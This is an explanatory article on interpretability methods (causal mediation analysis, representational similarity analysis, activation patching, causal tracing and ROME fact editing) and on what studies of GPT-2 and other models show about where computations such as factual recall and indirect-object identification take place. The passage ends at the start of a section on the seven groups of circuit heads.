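# Causal mediation and representational similarity analysis for locating reasoning circuits in large language models

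## How the two methods work

Causal mediation analysis and representational similarity analysis are two methods for working out which internal parts of a large language model carry out a given computation. A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training on very large amounts of text sets the network's weights, and no engineer specifies the steps by which it completes a sentence, resolves a pronoun or continues a pattern. Researchers have to infer those steps from the network's internal activity. In this field, called mechanistic interpretability, they typically look for a circuit, which is a set of connected model components that they claim carry out a particular computation.

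Causal mediation analysis (CMA) comes from epidemiology and statistics, where it is used to separate the routes by which a treatment changes an outcome. In a language model, the researcher replaces one internal activation and measures how the output changes. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and does not change the network. The researcher records a component's activity for many inputs, computes how similar that activity is for each pair of inputs, and compares the result with the similarities that a hypothesis predicts.

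### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which has two kinds of component.

An attention head reads information from earlier token positions and writes a vector at the current one. Its attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, determine how much it reads from each position, and a separate set of learned weights determines what information it reads. The layer's other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a feed-forward network that processes each position separately, so information can move between positions only through the attention heads.

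Attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector already present at a position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Because all components share this stream, later ones can read what earlier ones wrote. The output of a head in the fourth layer may therefore reach the prediction directly or through dozens of heads and MLPs in later layers.

At the last token position, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it exponentiates each logit and divides each result by their sum. That sum is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio p(A)/p(B), and the natural logarithm of this ratio equals the logit of A minus the logit of B. This logit difference is the most common output measure in circuit research because it isolates the choice between two answers from everything else the model might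 have produced.

### Occupations and pronouns in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, brought mediation analysis to language models. They studied which components of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models carry a gender stereotype from an occupation to a later pronoun. A typical prompt is "The nurse said that". Their measure of bias, y, is the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by the probability of the stereotypical one, so a value of 1 means no preference. In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1 percent and "she" about 22.4 percent, so y is about 0.14.

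They then replaced "nurse" with "man". The probability of "he" rose to about 31.5 percent, that of "she" fell to about 2.4 percent, and y became about 13.1. They measured the effect as the proportional change in y, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, because y varies greatly from one sentence to the next. Their dataset holds 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 occupations, but they excluded occupations that are gendered by definition, such as "actress", from the calculation. The effect in the small version of GPT-2 averaged about 112 over the remaining sentences. The same architecture with random weights gave 0.12, so the association comes from training and not from the design of the network.

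To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences in which the model has to connect two words, adapted from Winobias, a dataset for testing how systems resolve pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The more likely continuation is "was caring" if "she" refers to the nurse and "was screaming" if "she" refers to the farmer. Here y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring", and the change to the text replaces "she" with "he".

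To test a single head, the researchers first run the sentence with "he" and record the head's attention weights. They then run the sentence with "she", but force the recorded weights onto that head and let everything else compute as usual. Finally, they compare y in this run with y in the ordinary "she" run. Any difference must come from the change in the head's attention, because both runs use the same text.

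GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A handful, mostly in the middle layers, had far larger effects than the rest, a pattern that did not appear in the randomly weighted network. Vig and colleagues also intervened on groups of heads, adding at each step the head that most increased the joint effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six added were in layers 4 and 5. In one example the researchers inspected, one of the three strongest heads attended to the pronoun's stereotypical referent, another to the words just after that referent, and the third to the anti-stereotypical referent.

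The ten heads match the net effect of all 144. Many of the other 134 reduced the effect, so some contributions cancel in that total, and the match doesn't show that the other heads do nothing. The intervention also replaced only attention weights, so it could detect only changes in where a head attends. A head that attends to the same place in both sentences but passes on different content would have scored zero. For that reason, most later studies replace the head's whole output vector.

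### Total, direct and indirect effects

The hybrid run in the pronoun experiment is an instance of a general definition. Let x be the original input, x' the changed input and M the mediator, the component under study. M(x) is the value that M takes when the network processes x. Y(x, M(x')) is the output when the network processes x while the mediator holds the value it would have had under x'. Three differences follow:

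- Total effect: Y(x', M(x')) − Y(x, M(x))
- Natural direct effect: Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))
- Natural indirect effect (NIE): Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x, M(x))

The total effect is the difference in output between two ordinary runs with different inputs. For the direct effect, the researcher changes the input but holds the mediator at its original value, so the change can affect the output only through other paths. For the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the input the same and changes only the mediator.

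The distinction between direct and indirect effects goes back to Robins and Greenland (1992), who asked in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* how an epidemiologist could separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, generalized the definitions to include nonlinear systems. His example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To find the natural indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give each patient exactly as much aspirin as that patient would have taken while on the drug. Before this definition, researchers had no direct way to test for indirect effects. They could block the route through aspirin by holding aspirin constant, but they could not block the drug's own action and leave the aspirin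 route open by holding any variable constant.

In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Transformers are not linear, and subtracting both effects from the total leaves a remainder:

Y(x', M(x')) − Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x, M(x))

This is the interaction term. The first two terms give the effect of changing the mediator while the rest of the network processes x'; the last two subtract the effect of the same change while the rest processes x. If the change has the same effect in both settings, the interaction term is zero. In *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, VanderWeele (2013) treats this mediated interaction as a separate part of the total effect, alongside the direct effect and the "pure" indirect effect.

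The remainder can account for the entire total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the active protein, and the indirect effect is zero because the protein does nothing without the drug, yet treated patients recover. The opposite happens when either of two routes would suffice alone. The direct and indirect effects then each equal the total effect, so their sum is twice the total and the interaction is negative.

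A made-up example with logit differences shows how this bears on experiments. Suppose the four possible runs give these values:

| | Mediator as under x | Mediator as under x' |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network on x | 0 | 1 |
| Rest of the network on x' | 1.5 | 4 |

The total effect is 4, the direct effect 1.5 and the indirect effect 1, which leaves an interaction of 1.5.

Activation patching, the standard experiment of circuit research, fills in one cell of this table. The researcher prepares a clean prompt (x'), which supports the behavior being studied, and a matched corrupted prompt (x), in which the relevant information is different or missing. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores the component's activation, then runs the corrupted prompt, replacing the component's activation with the stored one. The output of this patched run is Y(x, M(x')), the upper right cell. Subtracting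 the output of the plain corrupted run gives the natural indirect effect, here 1 out of a total of 4. This effect is exact for a single pair of prompts. The average over many pairs, called the average indirect effect (AIE), estimates the component's typical effect on prompts of that kind, and researchers use it to rank heads.

Many studies patch in the other direction, putting the corrupted activation into the clean run. This fills in the lower left cell. The output falls from 4 to 1.5, and the loss of 2.5 is the indirect effect plus the interaction. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes both conventions. Each splits the total effect exactly into a direct and an indirect part, but they differ in which part includes the interaction. The same component can therefore account for 25 percent of the behavior when patched in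 one direction and 62.5 percent in the other, with no error in either experiment. Readers need to know the patching direction to interpret a reported share.

In the pronoun experiment, the problem was small. The direct and indirect effects of the ten strongest heads in GPT-2 small nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is nonlinear. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), their extended article, shows that the effects add up exactly only under an additional condition of no interaction, which held approximately in their data. This condition is not guaranteed to hold for other tasks, and it sometimes fails badly between heads, as the circuit for indirect objects will show.

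### What repeatable runs settle

Mediation studies on people rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check, including the assumption that there is no hidden confounding. A trial can assign the drug at random, but patients decide for themselves whether to take aspirin, and some unrecorded trait, such as the severity of the illness, may influence both that decision and their recovery. Columbia Public Health's methods guide *Causal Mediation* points out that analysts often ignore this assumption, and that even randomized trials can violate it because they rarely randomize the mediator.

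The other difficulty is the definition of the natural indirect effect, which refers to a patient who goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. As Pearl explains, the only way to learn that amount is to treat the patient, who then no longer counts as untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which participants switch between exposure and no exposure, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Statisticians call such quantities "cross-world" because they combine values from two incompatible histories, and Naimi (2014) reviews a long technical dispute over whether they have a clear interpretation.

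Neither obstacle exists in a trained network. The researcher can run the model on x', save the mediator's value, reset everything and run x with that value in place. The model doesn't change between runs because its weights are fixed, and the researcher knows the input exactly. Hidden common causes are also removed, because the researcher sets the mediator directly and its value no longer depends on other factors that might influence the output. Vig and colleagues note that they can produce the output for any sentence under any intervention they can think of, whereas each patient in a trial yields one outcome.

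An indirect effect measured in a network is better supported than nearly any mediation result in medicine. But it is specific to the replacement, output, and set of prompts that the analyst chose.

Patching transfers every difference between the two prompts that the component encodes, so the choice of prompts determines what the effect measures. Replacing "nurse" with "man", for example, changes the gender but also removes the occupation. The choice of prompts can also change where the strongest effects appear. When Vig and colleagues replaced the occupation with "man" or "woman" in GPT-2 medium, the neurons with the strongest individual effects were mainly in the first layer and the word embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network. When they replaced it with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the strongest neurons were spread over all layers.

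Component size matters just as much. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, criticizes researchers for often discussing mechanisms without defining their basic causal units, and argues that the right unit depends on the aim of the study. In the nurse sentences, replacing every neuron at the occupation's position reproduces the total effect by definition, because the occupation is the only word that changed, so it doesn't help locate the effect within the model. Testing neurons one at a time misses most of their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects add up to 4.0, compared with a joint effect of 112.3. For attention heads, the sum of separate effects stayed within about 11 percent of the joint effect.

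Some of the shortfall for neurons may come from the output measure. Suppose a mediator and a direct route each independently raise the logit difference by 1. In logits, the total effect is 2 and the interaction is zero. If the output y is instead a ratio of probabilities, each route alone multiplies it by 2.72 and both together multiply it by 7.39. The proportional effects are then 1.72, 1.72 and 6.39, which gives an interaction of 2.95 in the same network. Because contributions that add in logits multiply in ratios, thousands of small neuron effects will seem to reinforce one another more than they do. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under several alternative measures, which is some reassurance in their case, but whether two components interact still depends partly on the scale used to measure the output.

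The choice of prompts also affects the measured effects. For their main results on pronoun resolution, Vig and colleagues dropped sentences in which the text change moved y the wrong way, then dropped the weakest quarter of the remainder. This left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. In the smallest model, a compressed version of GPT-2, the average rose from 0.012 to 0.118. The filter is reasonable because a sentence on which the text change has almost no effect leaves little to trace through the heads. However, the filtered results describe the model only on sentences where it shows the stereotype, rather than on sentences about nurses and farmers in general.

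### Patching, ablation and decoding

Patching is one of several ways to examine a component, and studies that use different methods can appear to contradict each other when the methods measure different things. Patching tests whether the information that differs between two prompts passes through the component on its way to the output. A positive result does not identify that information. A head could carry "the subject is male", "the subject is not an occupation" or merely "the subject is the word *man*", and any of these could produce the same result.

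Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average over many inputs. This tests whether the behavior depends on the component at all. Suppose a head only marks that a pronoun should come next. It writes the same vector after "nurse" and after "man", so patching its output from one prompt into the other changes nothing and its indirect effect is zero, but deleting it could ruin the prediction of any pronoun. The model uses such heads to do the task, but patching between two prompts that both need them can't find them. The result of ablation also depends on the replacement value. Zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal operation, in which case the damage partly reflects an abnormal input to the later layers. An average is closer to normal activity, but it preserves whatever the component contributes to all inputs alike.

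In decoding, also known as probing, the researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as the stereotypical gender of an occupation, from a component's activations. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. This limitation led Vig and colleagues to mediation analysis. A representation may contain a property by coincidence, or because the property shares a cause with something the model does use. It is also hard to distinguish what the network had learned from what the classifier learned during its own training.

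Like decoding, RSA observes activations without changing them, so neither method can establish that a component influences the answer. A decoding classifier can succeed on a property that accounts for a tiny share of the variation in a head's output, as long as that share is consistent. But a high RSA similarity score requires the property to shape the overall arrangement of the outputs, so that prompts that share it lie closer together than prompts that don't.

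### Representational similarity analysis, step by step

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) developed the method in *Representational Similarity Analysis* to test computational models against measured brain activity. The units of a model don't correspond one to one with the cells or scanner voxels that produce the measurements, so they compared how similar the responses to different stimuli were within each system. If two images evoke similar activity in a brain region, they should also evoke similar activity in a good model of that region. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that a matrix of pairwise distances captures which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes and which it plays down.

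The same device works for attention heads. Here the thing to compare them with is usually a hypothesis, which has no activity of its own but does predict which prompts should look alike. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts that vary in the concept of interest and, independently, in features that ought not to matter, such as wording or format.
2. Run each prompt and record the head's output vector, usually at the last token.
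3. Compute the similarity of every pair of vectors. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The results form the similarity matrix. Neuroscientists tend to work with dissimilarities, which carry the same information with the order reversed.
4. Write down the design matrix, the similarities that the hypothesis predicts. In the simplest case a pair gets 1 if its prompts share the concept and 0 if they don't.
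5. Correlate the two matrices over all pairs, counting each pair once and leaving out the comparison of a prompt with itself.

For the last step most studies use Spearman's correlation, which replaces the values by their ranks and so requires only that the predicted order be right. An invented example is small enough to work by hand. Take two concepts, "give the opposite" and "give the plural", and present each in two formats, as a list of word pairs and as a question. Four prompts make six pairs. Suppose the cosines for some head are these:

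| Pair | Cosine | Rank | Predicted | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite (list), opposite (question) | 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Plural (list), plural (question) | 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Opposite (list), plural (list) | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Opposite (question), plural (question) | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Opposite (list), plural (question) | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Opposite (question), plural (list) | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

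Tied values share the average of their ranks. The mean rank in both columns is 3.5. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from that mean and adding the products gives 12. The squared deviations add up to 17 for the cosines and 12 for the prediction. The correlation is 12 / √(17 × 12), or about 0.84.

The score is below 1, even though both same-concept pairs rank above all the others, because the design matrix predicts ties (four pairs at 0 and two at 1) and any difference among the measured cosines within those groups lowers the score. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two groups. If the two same-concept cosines were 0.32 and 0.31 instead of 0.8 and 0.7, the ranks and the score of 0.84 would stay the same, though the head would barely separate the concepts.

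Using two formats lets the researcher distinguish a head that responds to the concept from one that responds only to format. In a format head, the high cosines, 0.8 and 0.7, would be for the two pairs that share a format. If the two same-concept pairs have cosines of 0.2 each and the last two pairs 0.3 and 0.1, this head scores about −0.42 against the concept design matrix and 0.84 against a matrix that predicts similarity by format. If the researcher had written all the "opposite" prompts as lists and all the "plural" prompts as questions, the two design matrices would have been identical, and no score could have distinguished the concept head from the format head. RSA can therefore show only that a concept's representation is invariant, meaning that it stays the same when wording, tokens, format or language change but the concept does not, and only for the features that the prompts vary.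 Experiments on networks with known features show that a score can mislead even when the prompts vary those features.

Some correlation between two matrices will arise by chance, and the ordinary significance test for a correlation doesn't apply because each prompt appears in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used randomization and bootstrap techniques instead. For randomization, the researcher shuffles the labels of the prompts, rebuilds the design matrix, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this many times to see how often shuffled labels give a correlation at least as high as the real ones. Four prompts are too few for this test to be useful. They can be sorted into two pairs in only three ways, so a third of all shuffles would match the score of even a perfect head. Real studies use more conditions. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry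 of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses 24 objects, which give 276 pairs, to compare brain scans, EEG recordings and the layers of an artificial network.

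## Factual recall: where a fact is processed and where it can be edited

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where the network retrieves this fact, then change the answer by editing the weights there. To find the location, they used causal tracing, which is activation patching with a noisy prompt. Causal tracing became a common way to choose where to edit a model, although later work has shown that it is a poor guide for this.

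### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle". The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. They then restored the residual stream to its uncorrupted value at one token and one layer, and measured that state's indirect effect as the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle". They repeated this for every token and layer, over 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly.

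The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27 percent to between 8 and 9 percent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Some states just before the prediction had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. The new finding was an earlier site at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring only the layer 15 state recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the total.

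That state is the sum of everything the earlier layers wrote, so its effect doesn't identify which components produced the information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. They also restored a state while keeping the MLP outputs at that token fixed to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. An early state seems to help only because the middle MLPs later process it.

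From this they proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add its remembered properties to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Individual facts don't always fit this pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame".

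### Noise, output measure and window size

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the settings of this experiment and found that the location it identifies depends on them. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts to replace a subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise. The MLP effects in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

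One explanation is that noise disrupts more than the fact. Noised embeddings do not occur in training, whereas a prompt about the Colosseum is ordinary text with a different answer. Zhang and Nanda's evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some heads copy the name they attend to, and on clean prompts they give the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads worked the same way but attended to "John". When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that control them recovered the full logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

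On some arithmetic tasks, Zhang and Nanda found a sharper peak with replacement than with noise, so they don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the peak. Patching also traces different information under the two corruptions. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum leaves intact whatever the model represents about both, such as their being famous European landmarks, so patching can't detect the components that supply it. Noise removes this shared information too.

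The output measure affects which tokens look important. With replacement, the summed effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference, so the middle tokens looked more important under the second measure.

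The shape of the probability function probably explains part of this. Suppose there are only two answers and corruption leaves the correct one 4 logits behind the other, with a probability of 1.8 percent. A component that restores 2 logits raises this to 11.9 percent, and one that restores 4 raises it to 50 percent. The second effect is twice the first in logits but nearly five times as large in probability, so strong sites stand out more on a probability map than on a logit map.

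Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In the name task, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 after replacement, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. One head known to suppress the correct name scored −0.022, within the range that Zhang and Nanda treated as unremarkable. The logit difference, which has no such floor, did reveal the head.

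Window size matters because layers interact. For windows of three, five and ten MLP layers, restoring the layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as summing their separate effects. Restoring a window may keep corrupted information from passing between its layers, or the layers may do something together that none does alone. Either way, the effect should be attributed to the whole window rather than to its central layer.

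Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where a suitable substitute exists, measuring the logit difference, and trying single layers before windows of layers. Meng and colleagues had corrupted tokens with noise, measured probability, and used windows of ten layers. Their finding that MLPs contribute more than attention at the end of the subject still roughly holds, but those choices account for much of how sharply localized the site appears.

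### Rewriting a fact

Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on their result. The last step of an MLP multiplies a vector k by a weight matrix W to produce the output v = Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which k is the key for a subject and v holds what the model remembers about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor proceeds as follows:

1. Record k at the last subject token after many short random prefixes, and average the results to get the subject's key, k*.
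2. Search for an output vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), where C describes how keys vary across ordinary text.

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For another key k, the output changes by v* − Wk* multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). This factor is near zero when k has little in common with k*, which is meant to protect other facts.

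Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After editing with ROME, the model preferred the new answer in essentially every case, and in 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answer should not have changed, it preferred the old answer 75.4 percent of the time, against 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9 percent on paraphrases but only 40.4 percent on related subjects. ROME worked best when applied at the last subject token and in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

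### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing shows where a particular fact is, it should predict which layer to edit to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, using windows of five MLP layers, and separately applied ROME at nine different layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved.

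The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and both together explained 94.8 percent. ROME worked at layer 6 even for facts that tracing located in layers 16 to 20.

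ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the failure at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases, related subjects and another dataset, and in GPT-2 XL. It also held when they located facts by setting representations to zero instead of adding noise. And if an edit works at nearly every layer, someone editing a fact doesn't need tracing to choose the layer.

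Hase and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be missing because tracing and editing have different goals. Tracing identifies which activations bring back the true answer after noise has damaged the subject. Editing requires knowing which weights to change so that an undamaged subject produces a new answer. If this difference explains the missing correlation, making the editing task more like tracing should restore it.

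Hase and colleagues tried this with four new tasks. In three of them, they trained the model to give the answer it had produced under noise, to stop giving the true answer, or to give the true answer more confidently. In the fourth, Fact Forcing, they kept the noise on the subject and edited the weights until the model gave the true answer, which matches tracing in both input and goal. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 percent of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. The clearest result was for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about 3 percent, compared with 1.5 percent elsewhere. The reply is therefore correct but explains only a small part of the gap.

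Another possible reason is that all layers write to the same residual stream, so a large enough change at one layer can outweigh what several others write. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, tracing can correctly identify the layers that now mediate "Seattle", even though editing many other layers would work equally well for writing "Paris".

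Conversely, a successful edit is weak evidence that the behavior was located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthful answering in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used decoding to choose the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector at these heads made answers more truthful than adding one at random heads. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and as well as fine-tuning across all heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The experiment concerns truthfulness rather than factual recall, but many localization studies use the same kind of evidence.

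### Tests from 2026

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares tracing with editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In both models, tracing and two other localization methods identified the early and middle MLPs at the last subject token. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits still succeeded well beyond the layers that tracing identified. The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it was computed from averages over facts, not from individual facts. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying all of them.

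The layer that tracing identifies can vary even for a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the layer also depends on how a rule is expressed in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while particular instances of it peaked in layers 13 to 15. Someone who chooses where to edit by tracing one phrasing may therefore miss the layers that matter for another.

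Tracing has helped modestly compared with a weak alternative. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing traced layers of Gemma3 instead of the last three raised a detailed measure of generalization from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered the corresponding measure of how well the edit spared other knowledge from 19.8 to 17.4. Choosing layers separately for each input gave 76.3 for generalization and 19.7 for sparing other knowledge. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) selects layers using gradients instead of mediation. The gradients estimate how a small change at each layer would alter the output.

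### Edited facts in longer chains of reasoning

All these tests mainly measure whether the model repeats the new fact. A harder test is whether the model can use the fact to answer a question that doesn't state it. For example, to name the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, a model must first identify the bridge entity, Portugal. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, studied such two-step questions in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 attention heads in 36 layers.

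They corrupted each question by changing its subject, for example from Fernando Santos to Lionel Messi, and restored one head at a time. For every head they measured two normalized indirect effects over 100 cases. One used the first-step question and the logit difference between the two bridge entities, and the other used the full question and the two final answers. Fifty-four heads recovered at least 1 percent of either difference. Zhao and colleagues called a head bridge-dominant if its effect on the bridge was more than twice its effect on the final answer, and final-dominant in the reverse case:

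| Group | Heads | Median layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge-dominant | 14 | 23 |
| Shared | 31 | not reported |
| Final-dominant | 9 | 31 |

Zhao and colleagues shuffled the labels of the bridge-dominant and final-dominant heads and rarely found a gap of eight layers or more (p = 0.016). They describe the observed gap as a shift in depth, not a clean separation, which is fair because more than half the heads are shared. They also measured the bridge effect with a separate prompt that asks for the bridge directly, so it doesn't establish that the same heads retrieve "Portugal" while the model answers the full question.

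The paper's editing method, MCircKE, selects connections in the network separately for each fact instead of using the 54 heads. It estimates the importance of every connection on a multi-step prompt, using a gradient-based approximation to patching, and keeps the most important ones (4,000 in GPT-2 Large). It then trains small additions to the weights of the components those connections join. The training data contain only the edited fact, without worked chains of reasoning.

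These location-based edits improved reasoning over edited facts. On questions of two to four steps, GPT-2 Large answered 50.4 percent correctly after MCircKE, 15.0 percent after ROME and 35.0 percent after CaKE, a method that trains on generated multi-step examples. The model recalled the edited fact itself more often after CaKE (71.7 percent) than after MCircKE (64.9 percent). In GPT-J, MCircKE's lead over CaKE on multi-step questions was smaller, at 59.3 percent to 56.3 percent.

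ROME may be weak here because it writes the new fact under a key taken from the subject's name. If the edited fact is Portugal's head of state, the question about Santos doesn't contain the word "Portugal", so the model may never produce that key.

Zhao and colleagues also varied which components they trained, on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large:

| Components trained | Edited fact recalled (%) | Multi-step questions correct (%) |
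|---|---|---|
| Selected circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Whole network | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| MLPs only | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Random connections, same number | 26.4 | 15.1 |

The random control provides little evidence about reasoning because those edits mostly failed to install the fact. The edits to the whole network and to the MLPs are more informative comparisons. Both installed the fact in roughly 60 percent of cases but left the model much worse at using it, so the choice of components matters for reasoning even if many layers can hold a fact.

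It is less clear that each fact needs its own circuit. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different facts overlap far more than random sets of the same size, so one general circuit for multi-step questions might work nearly as well. They didn't test this or compare edits to the bridge-dominant heads with edits to the final-dominant ones.

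## Indirect object identification: what single-head effects miss

Zhang and Nanda could check their patching settings against an already published circuit for one of their tasks. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had traced it by hand in GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The first clause names two people, and the second repeats the name of the giver, so the next word has to be the other name.

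Wang and colleagues built these sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time. A model could do this simply by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. Several of those heads have almost no effect when patched alone in one direction, but a large effect in the other.

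The corrupted prompts keep the template but use three unrelated names, so no name repeats and neither "Mary" nor "John" appears. The next word should still be a name, but the prompt no longer determines which one.

### Path patching

Activation patching measures a head's effect along all paths at once, so it doesn't distinguish a head that writes the answer directly from one that only influences another head. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which confines the change to the connection between one sender head and one receiver.

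The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or one of the three inputs of a later head. A head forms a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position, and these comparisons set its attention weights. It then uses the weights to combine the values, the vectors that carry the content from each position. The procedure for one sender and one receiver is as follows:

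1. Run the clean prompt and the three-name prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the three-name run. Hold every other head at its stored clean output, but let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record what the receiver gets as input in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.
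5. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary clean run.

Step 2 freezes the other heads, so the sender's change can't reach the receiver through them. It can still pass through MLPs, which Wang and colleagues count as part of the direct path.

The search for the circuit started at the final residual stream and worked backward. Patching heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). The next step took the queries of these three heads as receivers and found four more heads that influence them. Taking the values of those four as receivers led to a further set, and the search continued this way toward the input.

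### From the repeated name to the answer

The 26 heads fall into seven groups:

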